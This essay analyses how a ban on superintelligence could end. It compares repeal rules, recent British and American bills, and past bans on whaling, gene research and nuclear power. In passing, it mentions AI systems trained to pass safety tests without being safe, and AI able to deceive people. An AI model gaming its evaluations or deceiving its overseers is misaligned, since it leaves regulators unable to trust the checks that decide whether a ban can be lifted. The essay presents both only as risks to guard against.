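In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The philosopher Bruno Verbeek, discussing the political theorist Jon Elster's account of such cases, explains that people commit themselves when they act now to leave themselves fewer alternatives later. Self-binding therefore deliberately destroys option value, and it makes sense only for someone who expects to use the option badly.

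The idea has a long history in politics. *Ulysses Unbound* (2009), the online edition of Elster's book on the subject, quotes Spinoza's example of the Persian kings, who were worshipped as gods but could not repeal an established law. Spinoza took the example from the Book of Daniel, which also shows the danger of such laws. King Darius signs a law that his officials designed to trap Daniel, regrets it, and still has to throw Daniel to the lions.

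Supporters of an irrevocable ban can point out that companies expecting to profit from superintelligence would predictably lobby for repeal. If repeal were worth $1 trillion to them, raising its yearly chance from 2% to 3% would be worth about $10 billion a year. That increase would also reduce the ban's chance of lasting 50 years from 36% to 22%. Bostrom warns that even the push for a pause could lead AI companies to close ranks, play down the risk and marginalise safety researchers. Officials would then have less help from the people best able to warn them that a repeal was premature.

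A ban that might end also gives states a reason to stay ready to build. They could keep research teams together, store chips or improve their algorithms in secret, which would leave less time to undo a wrongful repeal. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could, in a little over two years, match a leader that had stopped. But Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a ban, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

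One state's power to repeal a ban can also give other states a reason to race. In an example of Carlsmith's, a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. The country does better to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but to race if it expects the rival to build. If a ban needed all ten of its member countries to stay in, and each had an independent 2% chance of withdrawing each year, the ban would have only a 13% chance of lasting ten years.

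Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that a country which understood the danger would have no incentive to race and would want to help enforce a treaty. This is plausible if they are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, including whoever built it. But a ban would have to survive many changes of government, and a new leader who thought the danger was exaggerated might withdraw even if every other country stayed in.

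### Why nobody can bind a whole society

Elster came to doubt that the story of Ulysses fits politics. In the book's original *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), he credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding. He adds that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

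In a related essay, *Ulises revisitado*, Elster imagines a constitutional assembly in which 51% of the members want to protect property but fear that the public will soon disagree. They pass a rule that only a two-thirds majority can change, binding their opponents and successors. A narrow majority that wanted to ban superintelligence could do the same, and it would bind many people not yet born.

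Such a majority might still be right about the danger, but it could not justify an irrevocable ban by saying that society had chosen to restrain itself. It would have to explain why its judgment should prevail over that of later majorities.

A society might not be able to make the ban irrevocable anyway. A person can put an inheritance into an account that the bank will not open for a year, but Elster points out that a society has nothing outside itself to hold it to its decision, except perhaps an international institution with the power to enforce it. Germany's constitution has an article that protects certain principles from amendment, but the article doesn't list itself among the protected parts. People can also act outside the constitution altogether. Tocqueville, who helped to draft the French constitution of 1848, thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to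 make a form of government eternal. He compared the French to lunatics who must not be tied up in case the restraint enrages them.

A ban that people cannot lift lawfully may end less carefully. A government facing a two-thirds rule might ignore the ban or leave the treaty, and development would then resume without anyone reviewing the evidence. Carlsmith thinks that permanent restraint is unrealistic because enforcement would be too imperfect, and that never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

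### How a temporary ban hardens

Bostrom fears the opposite, that officials will keep the power to repeal a ban and never use it. He lists among the possible harms of a pause that it "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that officials extend it indefinitely without formally making it permanent. A footnote suggests that the swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water shows hyperbolic discounting, the habit of discounting the near future much more steeply than the distant future.

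An official can sincerely intend to repeal a ban and still keep postponing it. Suppose lifting the ban would immediately cause 10 units of harm, through danger and disruption, and bring 15 units of benefit later. The official gives full weight to what happens this year and 60% weight to everything after it. Five years ahead, she values the repeal at 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3 units, so she plans to go ahead. When the date arrives, the harm counts in full, and the repeal is worth 0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1. Repealing the ban a year later still looks worth 3, so she postpones it, and she does the same the next year.

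Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such endless postponement, but an international ban that worked well would remove the competition.

Strict standards for lifting a ban could have the same effect even if nobody procrastinated. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would keep a ban until researchers had a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus. Other existential risks continue during the ban, so waiting could eventually add more danger than it removes. If researchers could never produce the proof, the ban would last for as long as anyone could enforce it.

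A legislature could also use self-binding against this kind of delay. If it expected its successors to procrastinate, it could commit them to lifting the ban automatically once two panels had approved. But this would also bind them to go ahead if they noticed a danger that the panels had missed.

### Whether later officials will judge better

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who tells them to tie him up or the one who later begs them to let him go. They can trust the earlier one because the goddess Circe has told him what the Sirens do. Nobody today has comparable information about superintelligence, and later officials will probably have more than today's do.

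*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) examines the traditional view that people make a calm decision now to prevent an emotional one later. For superintelligence the order could easily be reversed, so the date of a decision doesn't show whether it was made calmly. A legislature might pass an irrevocable ban in the weeks after an AI disaster, and its successors might reconsider the ban calmly thirty years later. The traditional order is also possible, since the first legislature might act after long study and its successors might repeal the ban in a panic because a rival was about to break it.

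*Binding the Self* (2023) proposes a different test for agreements in which a person asks someone else to hold her to her present intentions. She has the authority to make such an agreement only to the extent that her present wishes reflect the values she will still hold later, and do so better than her later wishes will. An official who knew that lobbyists would wear her down could pass this test. It is much harder to apply to a ban that lasts a century, because the people living under it by then would not be those who passed it and might not share their values. If they had their own considered reasons for wanting superintelligence, their ancestors could not claim that the ban reflected their values better than their own wishes did.

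How good does later judgment have to be? Let a be the chance that later officials lift the ban if superintelligence is safe, and b the chance that they lift it if superintelligence is lethal. If p is the chance that it is safe, and a success is again worth 100 units and a catastrophe −300, a repealable ban is better than a permanent one when

p × a × 100 > (1 − p) × b × 300.

At p = 50%, a ban that can be repealed is better than a permanent one only if later officials are more than three times as likely to lift it when superintelligence is safe as when it is lethal. At p = 10%, they must be more than 27 times as likely. At p = 80%, even deciding by coin toss would be better than a permanent ban, though worse than building now. A pessimist can therefore expect later officials to judge fairly well and still oppose giving them the power to repeal.

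There is reason to expect later officials to judge better, because they will have the results of any research done during the ban and can read today's arguments as well as their own. Carlsmith suggests that people could also use the time to get better at reasoning, coordinating and making decisions in general before deciding about AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the researchers who eventually handle superintelligence should be so intelligent that they would never commit to a false scientific theory, even if everyone around them believed it.

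People made much more intelligent by biotechnology might be excellent judges of whether an AI system was safe, but others would have to trust them to use that ability for everyone's benefit. Carlsmith warns that enhanced humans might seek power for themselves, as people fear AI might. More generally, better understanding improves a decision only if the people who have it want the right things and others listen to them.

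Judgment could also get worse during a ban. Skills fade if nobody uses them, and Bostrom thinks a pause might bring a recession and a general pessimism in which people see politics as a fight over limited resources. Officials might then rush to build superintelligence to gain an advantage over their rivals. Later officials will probably know more than today's if the ban leaves safety research legal. Whether they will be less greedy or frightened is much less certain, and knowledge alone won't stop them from lifting the ban for a bad reason.

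### Four rules for ending a ban

The rule for repeal can make up for some weaknesses in later judgment, but a rule that guards against repealing the ban too early usually makes it more likely that the ban will be kept too long, and vice versa.

Under simple repeal, an ordinary majority can lift the ban at any time. Under supermajority repeal, lifting it requires a larger share of the vote, such as two-thirds. A sunset clause ends the ban on a fixed date unless officials vote to renew it. Under conditional repeal, officials can lift the ban only after certain conditions are met, such as approval by two panels.

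Suppose 100 legislators vote independently on whether to lift a ban on superintelligence. If superintelligence is dangerous, each has a 45% chance of wrongly voting to lift the ban, and if it is safe, each has a 60% chance of rightly doing so. If lifting the ban required a simple majority of 51 votes, they would lift it about 13% of the time when superintelligence was dangerous and 97% of the time when it was safe. If it required a two-thirds majority of 67, they would almost never lift it when superintelligence was dangerous, but would lift it only 9% of the time when it was safe.

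Real legislators follow their parties, so their errors are correlated and the two-thirds rule would protect people less than these figures imply. The rule would also let just over a third of the members keep a ban in force because they distrusted the evidence, or because they represented industries that superintelligence would ruin.

A delay between votes can guard against hasty repeal without giving a minority a permanent veto. Elster notes that Sweden requires two successive parliaments to pass a constitutional amendment, while in Norway one parliament must propose it and a later one must adopt it. If repealing a ban required two votes several years apart, a temporary panic would be unlikely to affect both, though a well-funded lobby could campaign before each.

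Under a sunset clause, a deadlock among officials ends the ban, even if nobody has concluded that superintelligence is safe. Under the other rules, a deadlock keeps the ban in place. If a ban needs renewal every five years and has a 90% chance of getting it each time, its chance of lasting 50 years is 35%, about the same as with a 2% yearly chance of repeal. But officials also have to make a fresh case for the ban every five years, so it can't stay in force just because they put off a decision. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses as a way to stop the institutions that enforce a ban from entrenching themselves.

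A ban that can be repealed once certain conditions are met could still lead to either mistake, allowing unsafe superintelligence or permanently blocking a safe one. Bostrom says that allowing development only once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that it could be difficult to specify sensible criteria precisely enough. Officials under pressure can declare that a system meets vague criteria. Even if the criteria are precise, developers can train a system to pass the tests without making it safe, or the tests may measure something that no longer matters by the time anyone uses them. If the criteria are too strict, nobody will ever meet them and the ban will stay in place.

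| Rule | What happens if officials are deadlocked | Mistake it makes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Simple repeal | The ban stays | Wrongful repeal, because a narrow majority has to win only once |
| Supermajority repeal | The ban stays | Wrongful retention, because a minority can block a justified repeal |
| Sunset with renewal | The ban ends | Wrongful repeal, because the ban can lapse without any finding of safety |
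| Conditional repeal | The ban stays | Wrongful retention if the conditions are too strict, wrongful repeal if they are vague or easy to cheat |

Someone who thinks superintelligence is probably lethal has good reason to prefer that repealing a ban require a supermajority or strict conditions, while a person who thinks it is probably safe, and worries about the people dying while the ban lasts, should prefer simple repeal or a sunset clause.

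Officials could lift a ban in stages by raising a limit on capability a little at a time, as under an adaptive speed limit, and reviewing the evidence after each increase. They could also make the ban easier to restore than to lift, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority to lift it but only a simple majority to restore it. That would help only if they discovered that lifting the ban was a mistake before anyone had built a system they could no longer stop.

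## How proposed bans would end, and how past bans did

Campaigners and lawmakers have written detailed rules for enforcing a ban on superintelligence, but very few for ending one. The October 2025 statement, a petition, makes lifting the ban depend on scientific consensus and public support but has no procedure for deciding whether either exists. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty, as does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Lawmakers in London and Washington introduced bills in September 2026. The American bill would ban superintelligence and place a temporary pause on less capable systems.

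| Proposal | Who could end it | What they would have to show | How they would end it | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Not specified | None |
| The two treaties | The member states | Nothing, if they all agree | Unanimous agreement, under general treaty law | No fixed date |
| UK bill | Parliament | Nothing | An ordinary Act | None |
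| US bill: ban on superintelligence | Congress, normally with the president | Nothing | An ordinary law | None |
| US bill: pause on advanced AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | That it is fully staffed and has set safety rules | By meeting those two conditions | No fixed date |

### Treaties of unlimited duration

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, which in arms control means only that it has no expiry date. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the members of any treaty can end it at any time if they all agree. They don't have to give a reason, so they could end this one without first proving that superintelligence is safe.

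In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on their book's companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody should build superintelligence "at all, at least in anything like today's world". They would hold governments to the same rule as companies, so no state could continue its own project while waiting for the ban to end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is meant to last until AI development can proceed without the risk of extinction. Both describe when a ban should be lifted, but member states could easily disagree about whether that time had come.

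A state that lost such an argument might leave. In a House of Lords debate published by Westminster Brief, one speaker cited a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention as encouraging precedents for international action. The nuclear treaty was presumably the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It had no end date, but it ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has no end date and is still in force, but a member can leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

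If a treaty on superintelligence had a similar clause, one government could withdraw from the ban based on evidence that only it had judged. Requiring every member to agree before the ban ended would then offer little protection.

### The British bill

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drew up. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from some months earlier, would allow a life sentence for anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops superintelligence in the UK. The text MPs debate may differ from this draft.

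The draft has no expiry date, no conditions for lifting the ban and no scheduled review. Parliament could repeal it like any other Act, by a simple majority in each House. If the Lords refused, the Commons could normally override them after about a year. The ban binds the Crown, so the government would also have to obey it until it was repealed.

Ministers would have to review almost all the measures that support the ban. They would check the register of companies that supply computing power at least once a year. Every six months, they would reassess the precautions required of AI developers, including whether they are stricter than the danger requires. Emergency orders against a particular developer would lapse after six months unless the Home Secretary reviewed them and explained to Parliament why they should continue. But ministers could not lift the ban itself through any of these reviews.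 They could add to the lists of restricted resources, abilities and research goals, but they could not remove the items that the draft requires, such as computing power and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, without Parliament.

The ban could also narrow without anyone repealing it. The draft defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. If those bodies became so well defended that a given system could no longer overcome them, that system would fall outside the definition. Its developers might still be breaking the law, though, because the draft separately forbids work on automating AI research.

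Gathering evidence for repeal would be risky for researchers. People who deliberately worked on superintelligence could not defend themselves by showing that they hoped to benefit others, followed a voluntary safety code or did the work as a sideline to other research. A court deciding whether someone had been reckless could give credit for extra precautions meant to prevent superintelligence, but not for precautions meant to manage it. After a conviction, the court would have to order the model's weights, code and research records destroyed unless investigators needed them. A later Parliament could repeal the Act within weeks but could not recover what had been destroyed.

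The draft would also require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban. It lists what the international agreement should contain, such as inspections and ways to persuade other countries to join, but the list includes no way to end the agreement. If Britain joined, Parliament could still repeal the domestic law, but Britain would then be in breach of the treaty unless it withdrew.

Sobel's bill is unlikely to get that far. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK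 govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The Commons scheduled the next debate for 13 November 2026, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected the bill to make little further progress.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, wants other countries to copy the bill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat, and that countries should ban superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else builds it. He again gives no terms for lifting the ban. He wouldn't need any if he expects the threat to last for as long as anyone could build superintelligence, but he doesn't make that argument.

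### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill's two restrictions would end in very different ways.

In the sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders says that the law "will permanently ban the development of artificial superintelligence". The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no end date and no test for lifting the ban. It says a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that is built.

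This ban is meant to be permanent, but Congress could undo it by passing another law, as Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Repeal would need a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Sanders and Casar's bill has no special protection against repeal, but repealing it would still be much harder than repealing an Act in Britain.

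Some of the bill's supporters may not want the ban to last forever. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, as saying a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

The second restriction is a pause on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Until then, companies could not train or modify these systems, or deploy ones they hadn't yet released. Afterwards, they would need a charter from the department to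 build or sell them.

The pause could end without anyone concluding that advanced AI had become safer, because both conditions concern the regulator. An administration that disliked the pause could end it early by hiring quickly and writing weak rules. One that liked it could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty, and Congress could do the same by refusing to fund the staff, even if most members thought the pause had gone on long enough.

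The ban might depend on how officials interpret the word "most". The sponsors' early summary defined superintelligence as AI that could match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill they introduced three weeks later covers AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains. It might therefore allow a system that equalled people at many tasks but surpassed them at few, which the earlier definition would have banned. A department that wanted to relax the ban could count domains in a way that exempted more systems, without asking Congress to repeal anything. It would have less freedom if the bill's other limits still applied. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that these cover warning signs such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons.

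The bill would also require the government to seek international agreements. Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. If the talks failed, those people would have an argument for repeal, and they might find a president willing to support it. The week the bill was introduced, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call.

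In November 2026, the bill was still in committee. Democrats had just won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, a co-sponsor, wanted the ban at the top of the party's agenda. But unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Even if every Democratic senator voted for the ban, they would be four votes short of ending debate and eleven short of overriding a veto. If the ban became law, the same rules would let 41 senators block its repeal.

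### How long a policy lasts after a close vote

Lawmakers can repeal laws but may rarely do so. The age of existing laws is poor evidence of how often they do, since a law might last for a century simply because people still want it. Finding out whether passing a law makes a difference by itself requires comparing that law with a similar proposal that failed.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff made this comparison in *Persistence in Policy*. He tracked more than 800 policies that voters in American states had narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote has almost the same support as one that gets 49.5%, and something as trivial as the weather might have decided the results. Any large difference in what happens to the two policies afterwards is therefore probably due to the vote itself. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity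 design.

Freitas-Groff estimated that passing a referendum made the policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. He found similar persistence in laws passed by Congress and state legislatures, and in referendums abroad. He thinks this is because people stop paying attention to an issue once they have voted on it. Many policies are therefore in place, or missing, for reasons that have little to do with what voters want now.

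These estimates imply that repeal is rare. Even if nobody ever adopted the policies that narrowly failed, more than 40% of those that narrowly passed would still have to be in force a century later. If the chance of repeal was the same every year, it was below about 0.9%, because 0.991¹⁰⁰ is roughly 40%. At the 2% annual chance used in the earlier example, only 13% of policies would last a century.

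A ban on superintelligence that behaved like these policies would probably outlast the reasons for it. That should worry anyone who supports a ban only because a later government could lift it. It should also worry critics who would rather wait and ban superintelligence only if the danger becomes clearer, because if a ban narrowly failed today, one would probably be less likely to exist decades from now, even if people had come to want it.

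The estimates may exaggerate how long a ban would last, because few state policies keep an industry from a product that might be worth trillions of dollars. AI companies would have a strong incentive to keep the issue in the news. Public attention can also return when technology makes it possible to do what a law forbids. In the Lords debate, a speaker recalled that Baroness Warnock's committee had proposed a rule against growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, long before anyone could do so. The rule was easy to keep while no one could grow embryos that long. In 2016, two research teams grew embryos for almost 14 days, and scientists soon began to argue for a later limit. The 14-day limit remains law in Britain, but the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket opposition to longer experiments in 2021.

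### Recombinant DNA: a pause that its authors ended

In a July 1974 letter, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. The moratorium was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the organisms from spreading.

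The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments was meant to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Because either condition was enough, the moratorium was much easier to lift. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They still knew little about how dangerous the experiments were, but they agreed that most could go ahead if the precautions matched the likely risk. For the riskier work, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The conference still advised against a few of the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as researchers did more experiments without causing harm.

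The moratorium was easy to end for several reasons. It was voluntary, so no legislature had to vote. The scientists who proposed it wanted to do the experiments themselves, and they had called for the conference in the same letter. Most importantly, they could replace the ban with containment that seemed good enough. The October 2025 statement would lift its ban only if both of its conditions were met, and one of them is a consensus that superintelligence will be safe. Berg's colleagues would have waited much longer if they had needed a consensus that every experiment was safe.

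### Gain-of-function research: a pause that ended with new rules

In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It promised to use the pause to assess the risks and benefits and write a new policy. An advisory board studied the question and commissioned a technical assessment. In December 2017, the health department published a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause the same day.

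The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end in much the same way, when officials had a system for reviewing projects. The earlier pause could be repealed in 2017 because the executive branch had imposed it and could lift it without Congress, and because everyone knew what officials had to produce first. Nobody claimed that the research had become harmless. Officials still took more than three years to write rules for a small field of research, and a new department responsible for all advanced AI might well need longer.

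The government later restored the restriction as easily as it had lifted it. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

### Whaling: a planned review that never led to repeal

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. It promised to keep the ban under review and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects and consider other limits. The moratorium is still in force more than thirty years after that deadline.

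The commission's Scientific Committee developed a method for calculating how many whales people could catch without endangering a population. The method was designed to be cautious when the data were poor. The commission declined to adopt it in 1993, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. A year later the commission accepted the method in principle but would not apply it until members agreed on an inspection system, which they never did.

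The voting rule made this deadlock possible. Changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1982, 25 countries voted for the moratorium and 7 against, which was just enough. In 2018, Japan proposed resuming some commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27, when it needed 51 of the 68 votes. By then, many governments opposed killing whales at all, so evidence that a population had recovered could not persuade them.

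This is the clearest example of a conditional ban outlasting its original justification, although the promised review was weaker than a condition for repeal because it obliged members to consider new limits but not to adopt any. If lifting a conditional ban on superintelligence required a three-quarters vote, just over a quarter of the members could likewise keep it in place after the scientists were satisfied. Those who thought even safe superintelligence undesirable would have good reason to vote that way.

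The moratorium on commercial whaling has lasted partly because its strongest opponents didn't have to obey it. Norway had formally objected, which exempted it under the commission's rules, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed in 2006. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

### Nuclear power in Sweden: repeal by two votes

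Swedes voted on nuclear power in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot involved eventually giving it up. Parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010 and banned new ones. In 1987, after Chernobyl, it also made it illegal to draw up plans or estimate costs for building a reactor in Sweden, which critics called the "thought ban".

Sweden's parliament repealed the ban on preparing to build reactors in 2006. In June 2010, it voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones at the same sites. The four governing parties had agreed on this the year before, when the Centre Party, a longtime opponent of nuclear power, accepted a compromise. Climate change had given politicians a new reason to want electricity without carbon emissions. Most of Sweden's reactors were still running, so the country had kept the engineers, companies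 and regulators it would need. Changing the law took only a simple majority, and the ban would have easily survived under a two-thirds rule.

Sweden's repeal made it legal to build new reactors again, but it did not bring back the two that had already closed at Barsebäck, and fifteen years after the vote, nobody had started to build a replacement. New reactors are expensive, and investors had seen that a majority of two votes could change the law. If a government lifted a ban on superintelligence, companies might also hesitate to invest, although they would probably be far keener to build superintelligence than Swedish companies were to build reactors.

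### Why these precedents are weak evidence

The four cases suggest that a ban is easier to lift when a simple majority, or whoever imposed it, can end it, and when other rules are ready to replace it. But four contrasting cases are not a representative sample, and none involved a technology that could end all later choice the first time someone broke the ban.

These bans could still protect most of what they were meant to protect even when people broke them. A moratorium that stops 95% of whaling saves most of the whales it was meant to save. If a ban stops 19 out of 20 attempts to build superintelligence and the twentieth kills everyone, it has only delayed the disaster. The whaling commission could tolerate Norway's objection for decades, but a ban on superintelligence might fail with a single such exemption, so whaling's long record of imperfect compliance is an alarming precedent.

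The ease with which governments restored old restrictions is misleading for the same reason. The United States could suspend gain-of-function funding in 2025 because nothing since 2017 had removed its ability to do so. Biologists could relax their guidelines step by step because each round of experiments gave them evidence about the next, and they would probably have had time to respond to a mistake. One of the main disputes is whether developers could approach superintelligence in similar steps.

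Even with many more cases, a substantial risk could go undetected. Suppose a historian found 30 bans on dangerous technologies and none had ended in an irreversible catastrophe. If each had carried a 9.5% risk of one, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophes (0.905³⁰). Thirty bans without a catastrophe therefore could not rule out a risk close to the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. The historian's sample would also be biased, because nobody would be alive to study a ban whose failure had caused human extinction.

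Many governments and companies expect superintelligence to bring enormous wealth or military power, so they would probably press harder for repeal than opponents of past bans did and have more reason to cheat. Sweden, by contrast, didn't fear that a rival would dominate the world by building reactors first, and by 1982 whaling was a minor industry in most of the countries that voted to stop it.

Past bans are more useful for judging the danger of keeping a ban too long than the danger of lifting one too early, because people live through the first mistake and can study it. The bans on whaling and Swedish nuclear power show that a ban can last for decades after many of its expert advisers think it should end. There is no comparable record of what happens when somebody lifts a ban too early and cannot restore it.
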